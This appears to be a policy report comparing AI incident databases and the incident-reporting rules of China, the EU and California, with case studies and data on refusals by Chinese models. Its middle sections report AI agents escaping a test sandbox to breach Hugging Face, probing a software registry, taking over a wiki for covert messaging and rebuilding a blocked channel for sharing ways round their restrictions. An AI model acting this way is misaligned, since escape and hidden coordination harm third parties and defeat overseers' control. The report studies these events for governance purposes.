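CSET's AI Harm Framework divides harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of human rights, usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on a society's norms. Both kinds must be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. CSET adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, and by 2024 annotators had labelled 214 of the database's roughly 750 incidents with it.

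This division sorts harms by whether they can be observed, not by how serious they are. A broken laptop is tangible and a racist hiring decision may not be, though most people would consider the decision worse. The framework helps show how much of the record rests on observable facts, but a legislator who took "tangible" to mean "serious" would misread it.

AIAAIC sorts harms by what or whom they affect. It groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The psychological harms include addiction, over-reliance and radicalisation. Cultural harms include "cultural dispossession", such as the loss of a community's ways of speaking, and political harms include electoral interference, political instability and loss of trust in institutions.

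Abercrombie and colleagues compared their classification with CSET's framework and found that CSET's covers six of their nine types of harm, omitting autonomy, psychological and reputational harm. Both cover political and cultural harm, so they differ there mostly in detail.

Some of AIAAIC's categories resemble Chinese ones. "Societal destabilisation" covers strikes, demonstrations and other unrest resulting from, for example, disinformation or unfair algorithms. "Historical revisionism" means reinterpreting "established/orthodox" accounts of history, deliberately or not. The new account doesn't have to be false, so an essay that criticised Mao could fit. But AIAAIC also lists loss of freedom of expression and the "chilling effect" of self-censorship, so a chatbot's refusal to discuss Mao could count as a harm too.

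The volunteers did not have to choose between these positions, because their labels have no legal consequences and they can give one event several labels. A government that required companies to report both kinds of harm would have to say which one a company should risk. AIAAIC's list therefore shows that people outside China also worry about harm to social order, but not that they would accept a duty to suppress the content.

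AIAAIC's annotators also mark each harm as actual or potential. They may mark it as actual only if a public source explicitly says it happened, and as potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. For a harm like "loss of trust in institutions", the label therefore often depends on how a journalist or expert first described the effect.

### How the totals change

Many of the latest additions to the AI Incident Database count as incidents only if the definition includes intangible harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 by theme, and did the same for the 148 added from May to July. The table below merges similar themes.

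| Theme | February–April | May–July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 | 49 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Gambling, pricing and employment | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 10 | 19 | 29 |
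| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The first two rows total 45 cases and contain most of those in which someone could have been physically hurt. The next three mainly concern money, data and property, and bring the total to 125. The last five mostly concern intangible harm and roughly double the total to 257. Political cases outnumber those involving vehicles, robots and other physical systems.

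These figures are rough because Atherton grouped the incidents by theme, not by harm. For example, the strike on the Iranian school is in the last row although it killed people, and some of the scams failed without anyone losing money. Few of the 257 incidents would meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, even though many hurt someone.

The choice of categories similarly affects how much environmental harm a database records. Only one incident in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. AIAAIC's environmental category, by contrast, includes carbon emissions and the electricity and water that data centres use. By that definition the harm is widespread, but it comes from the industry as a whole and seldom from one event.

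The OECD shows about 19,000 entries and the AI Incident Database about 1,600. The OECD counts hazards as well as incidents, and its software can process far more stories than a few editors can. A wider list of harms does not explain the difference, because both databases cover intangible harm.

### What one record can contain

Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure how much harm AI does, because entries differ widely in scale. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Another covers an automated system that wrongly banned the accounts of more than 8,000 Discord users. A third covers a single crash, in which a delivery robot hit a Chicago bus shelter.

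Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, describe four kinds of difficulty. Some incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch benefits scandal, it is unclear exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use or when the harm to families ended. An editor could also treat each family as a separate incident. Other failures repeat, as when a translation tool makes the same sexist error for thousands of people. The editors call a close repeat a "variant" of a known incident.

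Harm to society as a whole is even harder to establish. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the 2020 US result. The database's editors included the case because polarised debate may harm a society, although it is not clear that any one viewer suffered harm. Chinese officials make a similar argument about rumours, but an entry in the database does not require anyone to remove the videos.

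The fourth difficulty is missing information. News stories seldom include the model version or the number of people affected, and sometimes even the developer does not know. Nobody can prove what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues think databases should record this uncertainty openly, and point to a classification of technical failures that labels each cause as "known" or "potential".

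The current guide allows an entry for a whole disinformation campaign as well as entries for individual videos within it. This helps readers who want either level of detail, but anyone who adds up the entries may count the same video twice.

### How often labellers agree

People who label incidents often disagree, even with detailed instructions. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement over CSET's labels but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Intangible harm is especially hard to label because it is often unclear whether the harm occurred or only could have occurred.

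In 2026, the MIT tracker's developers tested how consistently reviewers rate incidents. Their scale rates ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and MIT AI Risk Initiative says it builds on CSET's classification and adds measurable criteria. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which statisticians usually call "fair". They scored 0.56, or "moderate", when choosing a risk level under the EU AI Act.

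Ten incidents and two reviewers are too few for a firm estimate. This kind of score can also be low when most ratings fall in the same category, as they might if most incidents cause negligible harm of most types. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who wants to base a reporting threshold on severity. The two reviewers had the same sources and written criteria, whereas a company judging its own incident would also have a stake in the rating.

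AIAAIC's volunteers tested their classification in nine rounds between February and April 2024, producing more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. They used disagreements between annotators to revise the definitions, but do not expect ever to reach perfect agreement. Nobody outside the group had tested the categories at that stage, and people who had not helped write them might have agreed less.

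Language models can now label incidents about as reliably as these human reviewers. MIT compared eight models' labels with those the two reviewers settled on after discussion. With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, cause and general type of risk, but four did worse than chance on EU risk levels. After the developers added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached at least the human level on all five classifications.

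Opus 4.6 proposed those clarifications after processing the models' reasoning about the ten incidents, and the developers tested them on the same ten, so the improvement may be smaller on new incidents. The developers plan to set some incidents aside for future tests. Matching the human level on severity is also a modest achievement, because that level is only 0.31. Automated labels are more useful for consistency. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when it repeated a task, which makes it easier to compare years, as long as nobody changes the model or its instructions.

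### Kosovo, China and the English-language press

At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated election videos there led to a deliberate search of local coverage, which then moved on to older stories. This suggests that English-language searches can miss many incidents in countries where nobody has searched local coverage as carefully. The number of entries is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm in Kosovo.

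In the previous batch, similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites turned up fake advertisements in which well-known local doctors appeared to recommend creams and pills. The ads relied on local viewers' trust in these doctors, so foreign reporters had little reason to notice the scams. Atherton asks for more submissions from sources in other languages.

The bias towards English-language and US events is hard to measure because nobody knows how many incidents occur in each country. The MIT tracker's developers warn that voluntary reporting inevitably produces some sampling bias. The OECD's monitor ranks news outlets within their own countries, partly for a fairer geographical balance. This can help a story in a major Brazilian newspaper compete with one in an American newspaper, but the monitor still misses events that no outlet covers.

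There does not appear to be a study of how well these databases cover China. The two roundups include at least a few incidents there:

- Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, stranding some passengers;
- a robotaxi in Zhuzhou hit two pedestrians;
- a humanoid robot reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang;
- Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with some code.

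All four are embarrassing for a company but safe for a Chinese journalist to report. A chatbot's attack on the Party would be much riskier to describe, and the company would have to delete the evidence. Public databases therefore probably miss many of the content incidents that Chinese rules emphasize most. The iFlytek essay became public through social media, and a company that acted faster might have prevented a similar essay from becoming known. A low count for China could reflect effective content controls, censorship of the news, or database editors who do not read Chinese.

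### Press attention and official secrecy

These databases measure what the press finds interesting, which is the strongest reason to distrust them. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of attention and others are losing it. A theme's share can shrink because the harm has become rarer or because it is no longer news. The overall trend is also ambiguous. OECD (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable, and OECD now says on the monitor's website that their share of AI news has fallen.

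Press coverage also favours harms that people can see. Around half of the incidents in the MIT tracker now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A deepfake has to reach an audience to work, so somebody usually notices it, whereas biased hiring software is much harder for outsiders to spot. Only five of the 148 incidents from May to July concern employment, pricing or profiling, and lawsuits revealed some of those. The EU's duty to report rights breaches may eventually fill some of this gap.

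Official reports arguably have worse gaps than the public databases for anyone outside government. California will publish only anonymised totals, and China does not appear to publish the reports that companies file under Article 14. Official definitions are also narrower. A researcher who relied on SB 53 would learn almost nothing about sexual deepfakes, false arrests or voice-cloning scams, which all appear repeatedly in the AI Incident Database.

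This reply is convincing about which harms exist, but not about how common they are. A legislator can learn from a single well-documented case that a harm is missing from the law, however the editors found it. But nobody can tell whether false arrests are increasing, or whether chatbots cause more harm in one country than another, without knowing how many cases never reached the press. Atherton warns readers of the roundups not to treat the clusters as measures of frequency.

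The databases also lack the technical details that engineers would need to prevent similar incidents. Wei and Heim argue that the databases would need support from companies and governments to contribute much to safety. Dixon and Frase call reports from the public "invaluable, but insufficient" and propose combining them with compulsory reports from companies and voluntary reports from professionals. They want all three kinds of report to use the same basic classification, because AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database define harm differently, which makes their data hard to combine.

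Even when reports are compulsory, an independent record would give the public something to compare them with. California's first annual summary is due in 2027. If it lists no critical safety incidents for a period in which the AI Incident Database recorded deaths linked to chatbots, readers could ask whether companies failed to report the deaths or the law didn't require them to.

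## Five events under each set of rules

Applying the Chinese, EU and Californian rules to the same five events shows how much they differ better than comparing their wording does. Some of the laws were not yet in force when the events happened, and most of the events mainly affected one country, so the comparison below treats each law as already in force and each event as having happened where that law applies. It also treats the allegations in two lawsuits as true, although both companies deny them.

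### The events

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and some service credentials, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. They also got into four accounts on other services. Nobody reported an injury.

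On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims in posts on X, the social network xAI owned. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It said the cause was an update to the software around the chatbot, not the underlying language model. The update had been live for about 16 hours.

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the software screened out applicants by race, age and disability. Workday says employers make the hiring decisions.

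On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the driver-assistance system had been steering at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car crashed within a few seconds.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

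### What each set of rules requires

The table gives a reason for each "not reportable": another law covers the event, the harm falls below the threshold, or the definition does not recognise the harm. "Procedures" refers to China's 2025 cybersecurity reporting rules. The section number in the last column is the part of California's Business and Professions Code where SB 53 defines a critical safety incident.

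| Event | China | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Unclear: Procedures, depending on the grade | Not reportable: Article 73 (other law) | Unclear: Article 55(1)(c), because of Article 2(8) | Not reportable: § 22757.11 (threshold) |
| Grok's posts | Reportable: Interim Measures, Articles 4 and 14 | Not reportable: Article 73 (other law) | Unclear: Article 55(1)(c), rights category | Not reportable: § 22757.11 (harm not recognised) |
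| Workday's hiring software | Not reportable: Procedures (other law) | Reportable: Articles 3(49) and 73 | Not reportable: Article 55 (other law) | Not reportable: § 22757.11 (other law) |
| Xiaomi crash | Not reportable: Procedures (other law) | Not reportable: Article 2(2) (other law) | Not reportable: Article 55 (other law) | Not reportable: § 22757.11 (other law) |
| Adam Raine's death | Reportable: Interim Measures, Article 14 | Not reportable: Article 73 (other law) | Reportable: Article 55(1)(c) and Code of Practice | Not reportable: § 22757.11 (threshold) |

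None of the five events is reportable in all three places, and none is reportable in California. But ten of the thirteen "not reportable" answers were given because another law covers the event. Those ten reflect differences in scope, so they are weak evidence of what a government considers harmful.

The Xiaomi crash, which killed three people, is not reportable under any of the rules compared here, but governments would probably still learn of it. Traffic and vehicle-safety rules cover it in China and the EU, and the US federal order on automated vehicles would require the manufacturer to report it.

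The Workday case is different because the other laws that cover it ban discrimination without requiring anyone to report it. Chinese employment law, like US civil rights law, bans discrimination in hiring, and Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination on grounds that include age and health. But the Measures cover only generative services for the public, and the cybersecurity procedures do not apply either, because biased rankings do not damage a network. All three governments object to at least some of what Mobley alleges, but only the EU requires the software's developer to report it.

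SB 53 recognises the types of harm in the two cases where California's answer depends on a threshold. The Hugging Face breach caused neither an injury nor a catastrophic loss. In the Raine case, one death would be enough if someone had lost control of the model, but a chatbot that gives its user harmful answers is not obviously out of control. SB 53 may also not apply to GPT-4o, the model Raine used, which probably exceeds the EU's computing threshold but may fall short of California's higher one. OpenAI has not published the figure.

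Grok's posts in California are the only clear case of an event that the rules don't recognize as an incident. SB 53 has no category for hateful text, and the First Amendment would probably prevent the state from adding one. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Elon Musk to complain about the posts, but xAI had no legal duty to report anything.

EU law treats incitement to racial hatred as a harm, but mostly leaves it to national criminal law and the Digital Services Act. It is unclear whether Grok's posts also breached an obligation "intended to protect fundamental rights", as the AI Act's definition requires. xAI's explanation also matters because Article 55 applies to models. If the fault lay entirely in the surrounding software, xAI could argue that the model had not caused the incident, but this argument would be weak because the model still wrote the posts.

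It is unclear whether China's rules would cover the Hugging Face breach. The Interim Measures probably would not cover the prototype, because they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The cybersecurity procedures could apply, but only if the incident ranked in one of the top three grades, and the duty would fall mainly on Hugging Face as the operator of the compromised network. Access to a few internal datasets might not rank that high.

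EU privacy and cybersecurity laws also put the main reporting duty on the victim. HSF Kramer notes that a company has 72 hours to report a personal data breach under the GDPR, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. The firm considers the AI Act distinctive because it also places a duty on the provider of the attacking model.

Adam Raine's death is reportable in both China and the EU, but for different reasons. The EU rules would require a report because he died. In China, Article 14 would require one because of what the chatbot wrote, since Chinese rules on protecting minors online ban content that induces self-harm or suicide.

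### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Grok's posts had contained only harsh criticism of a head of state. Something similar happened in the same week, when a Turkish court blocked Grok posts that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland's digital minister also said the country would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive comments about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians.

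If the target were China's president, the authorities would very probably consider the posts unlawful, and Article 14 would still require a report. If the target were the president of France, the posts would fit no obvious category in Article 4. In the EU, the answer under the general-purpose rules would change from unclear to no. Some member states punish insults to a head of state, but criticism alone does not breach a law that protects fundamental rights, and the EU Charter protects the critic. In California, the answer would still be no.

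If the content is political criticism instead of hate speech, the event is therefore classified the same way under the EU and Californian rules, but differently under China's. This is the clearest difference of values in the comparison. Lowering the threshold or extending the EU or Californian rules to more kinds of AI system would not remove it.

If the hiring software had wrongly rejected only one applicant because of her ethnicity, Article 73 would probably no longer require a report under the large-scale test in the Commission's draft guidance. The EU would still regard the rejection as a breach of her rights, so only the scale of the breach would change the result. The other columns would stay the same.

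Mobley alone received more than 100 rejections from many employers, all allegedly through Workday's software. Workday could see this pattern, but each employer might see only one rejected applicant. It is uncertain whether the Commission would count this as one small breach or a hundred when applying the large-scale test.

If the user in the Raine case had survived the suicide attempt after hospital treatment, the EU reporting deadline would be 15 days instead of 10. If the user had read the same messages and come to no harm, the EU rules for general-purpose AI would probably not require a report, because the AI Act requires actual harm. The result under China's rules would be the same in each version, because it depends on the text of the messages.

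The Xiaomi case would be treated differently if it had involved another type of machine, such as a lift. From August 2028, a fatal failure of a lift's AI safety software would be reportable under Article 73, although the victims would have suffered the same harm. If a hacker had disabled the car's software, China's cybersecurity procedures might also have applied, provided the attack had a wide enough effect on society.

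If the Hugging Face breach had cut off a clinic's access to a model it relied on and a patient had been harmed as a result, California would probably have required OpenAI to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The models would have behaved the same way, and OpenAI would have had just as much to learn from the failure.

### What OpenAI told the EU

European Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their models' attacks before telling the public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office.

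It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the intrusion in time. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July. HSF Kramer understood that OpenAI learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement, in which case a report before 21 July would have met the limit. But OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity and gives no date, so the five days may have started earlier.

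OpenAI was slower to report other incidents, if it reported them at all. In May 2026 its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers later made this public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed an incident report.

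Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months. Euractiv says OpenAI did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay".

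Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which is plausible, but the rules give the company some support. The wiki takeover involved about 18,000 posts and no demonstrated loss, and The Next Web notes that the Code sets no obvious reporting deadline for a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage. Under the OECD's definitions, the takeover may have been an AI hazard rather than an incident.

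A duty to report hazards might have given regulators a warning before the Hugging Face breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describes a presentation by OpenAI staff at a security conference. Before the breach, OpenAI had found and shut down a channel that its models were using to share ways around their restrictions. A model that was still running rebuilt the channel within two days, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the breach. A report after the first discovery might not have prevented the attack, but the AI Office could have asked how OpenAI knew the problem was fixed.

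### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype internally. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, agrees, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

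The Commission has described its position in at least three ways. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duty to assess and reduce risks runs "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. An unnamed official then told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

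If duties start with training, a developer has to manage the risk before anything goes wrong, but if they start with an escape, it may not learn that the Act applies until its model has attacked someone. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. He also said that the Act would need an update if the exemption really covered escaped models.

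The text of the Act partly supports the Commission, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models attacked a real company's servers, although OpenAI had not planned a real-world test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating outside its controlled environment. This seems right given the Act's purpose, but the wording supports it less clearly, since the legislators were probably thinking of tests that companies deliberately conduct in the real world.

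The Commission's strongest argument is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, as European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. The exemption for work done before release is hard to apply to a model that people can already buy. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards, which it did not sell, and that the unreleased prototype was mainly responsible.

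This may explain why Bastians and Herbosch consider the breach reportable but warn that later incidents may not be. If only the prototype had escaped, the case for reporting it would have been much weaker, even though OpenAI considered it the more capable model. Developers usually test their most capable models before release, so the exemption may exclude some of the incidents regulators most need to know about.

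Even if the Act applies, the breach has to count as a serious incident. HSF Kramer says this depends on its consequences, some of which were still under investigation in July. Unauthorised access to datasets does not in itself involve a death, and it does not clearly amount to an irreversible infrastructure disruption or serious harm to property. The Code's separate category for cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but the Code is voluntary, so a developer that had not signed it could more easily argue that it had nothing to report.

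The OECD monitor entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation of its classification, which cites a malfunction that directly led to an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure. The classification does not depend on whether OpenAI had placed the prototype on the EU market, because the OECD's definition covers an AI system's development as well as its use.

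### The Commission's questions

The Commission's first formal step under the new enforcement powers was much broader than the Hugging Face case. In August 2026 it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Soares reports that the questions covered protection against security threats, access for outside testers and monitoring of models after release.

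OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents about their incidents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests, Euronews reported in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A further set of questions followed in November. As Uuk relates, the Commission asked:

- how many incidents had occurred;
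- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

A complete incident report would already have answered much of this for each reported event. The question about the number of incidents also suggests that the Commission did not think it knew about all of them. Before Euronews published its report, the Act's scientific advisers had warned that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

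Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) says in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

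Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This would avoid part of the argument about what counts as a serious incident, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies whether or not a particular harm has occurred. The companies could still rely on Article 2(8). The incident definition determines what a company must report, but it does not limit what the Commission may investigate once it learns of an event in another way.

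It is also uncertain how much the AI Office can do to prevent another escape. Soares reports that the office can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell told MLex that it cannot restrict models from the European market, and that its most serious sanction is a fine. Even if the office can have a model withdrawn from sale, that would do little about a prototype that a company runs only on its own computers.

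### No known report in California

State officials considered the Hugging Face breach below the threshold for a critical safety incident report, and there is no public sign that California received one. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and Constantin reports that none of these events triggered the state's law. OpenAI could have sent a confidential notice voluntarily, but nobody involved has mentioned one.

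OpenAI therefore reported the breach to the EU, where lawyers dispute whether it had to, and apparently not to California, where it has its headquarters. The missing report results from SB 53's threshold, not from California caring less about AI systems that break into other companies. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the broader bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

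GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds gaps in the US state and EU systems and recommends that both require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would probably make the Hugging Face breach reportable in California and settle most of the dispute over testing in the EU. They would not change the answers for Grok's posts, because nobody disputes that Grok was on the market or that the posts appeared.

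## Do the definitions show what each government wants AI to be aligned to?

xAI would have to report Grok's antisemitic posts in China but not in California. It is tempting to conclude that the Chinese government wants AI systems trained not to write such things, and that California's government does not mind. On this reading, an incident list is a rough statement of a government's alignment target. China's list would point to political obedience, the EU's to respect for rights, and the US states' to avoiding disasters.

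### From a listed harm to a trained model

The best argument that the definitions show what each government wants AI to be aligned to is that they affect how companies train their models. A government lists a harm and punishes companies that cause it, so companies test their models for it before release. If a model fails, they remove the relevant text from its training data and train it to refuse or to answer differently. The model then behaves differently for every user.

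China has rules for each of these steps. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the Cyberspace Administration can fine a company or shut it down, and specialised teams audit models to see how often they answer politically sensitive questions appropriately. The paper also describes a campaign against AI misuse that the regulator ran from April to July 2025. According to the regulator's public reports, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during the campaign, and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

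The rules also cover most of the industry. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration China requires before public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

### Two thousand test questions

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that lists 31 risks, sets numerical thresholds for testing models and screening training data (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025, CSET translation). Its main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or "unhealthy". The developer must repeat the check after collection and then filter all the data before training.

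The standard also suggests that developers use the test questions to improve the model and then test it again, or fine-tune it on examples that people have labelled for safety.

An appendix, marked "for reference", explains how to assess compliance. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It also sets minimum numbers for each risk.

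| Group of risks | Risks in the group | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Individual rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Reliability | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |

These minimums suggest what the drafters cared about most, and politics is only part of it. The minimum is 450 test questions for discrimination, 400 for socialist core values, and only 20 for danger to someone's physical or mental health. The core-values group also includes terrorism, pornography and false information, and only three of its eight risks (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or social instability) are mainly political. But that group has the most keywords, and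 the minimums account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so a developer could devote most of the rest to politics.

The appendix describes a separate test for refusals, which uses one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

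The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse all questions about Chinese politics. Since the answers must also avoid "harming the national image", the developer's safest choice is to have the model give approved answers.

The chain is fairly convincing for China, but it starts with an older policy on content rather than the incident definition. That policy led to both the incident list and the test quotas. The 31 risks closely follow the content rules in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, and a regulator could delete "reactionary propaganda" from its incident categories without changing any test questions. The incident list is therefore evidence of what the government wants from AI, but probably not the main cause of how models behave.

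An incident list also leaves out what a government wants models to do well. GB/T 45654-2025 tells developers to make their models better at responding to what users intend and to keep answers consistent with common scientific knowledge. Both are alignment targets in Gabriel's sense.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Several studies have compared Chinese and other models on political questions. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. They chose subjects from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

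Some answers were also wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu rated. But BaiChuan, which refused most often, was completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time, so models that refuse more often do not always give more false answers.

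Most of those models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer ones, including DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

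When asked in English, the four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with petitions in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved organising people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Avoiding organised crowds of any kind therefore describes the target better than political obedience does, since an obedient model would presumably help with a rally for the government.

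The 2023 revision of China's incident categories dropped incitement to assemble and march. Anyone who used only the current list to infer what China wants AI to be aligned to would therefore miss one of the subjects that Chinese models refuse most often.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. On one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

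Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI's work is useful, but the agency has a stake in the results. The Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation was part of a White House plan for competing with China.

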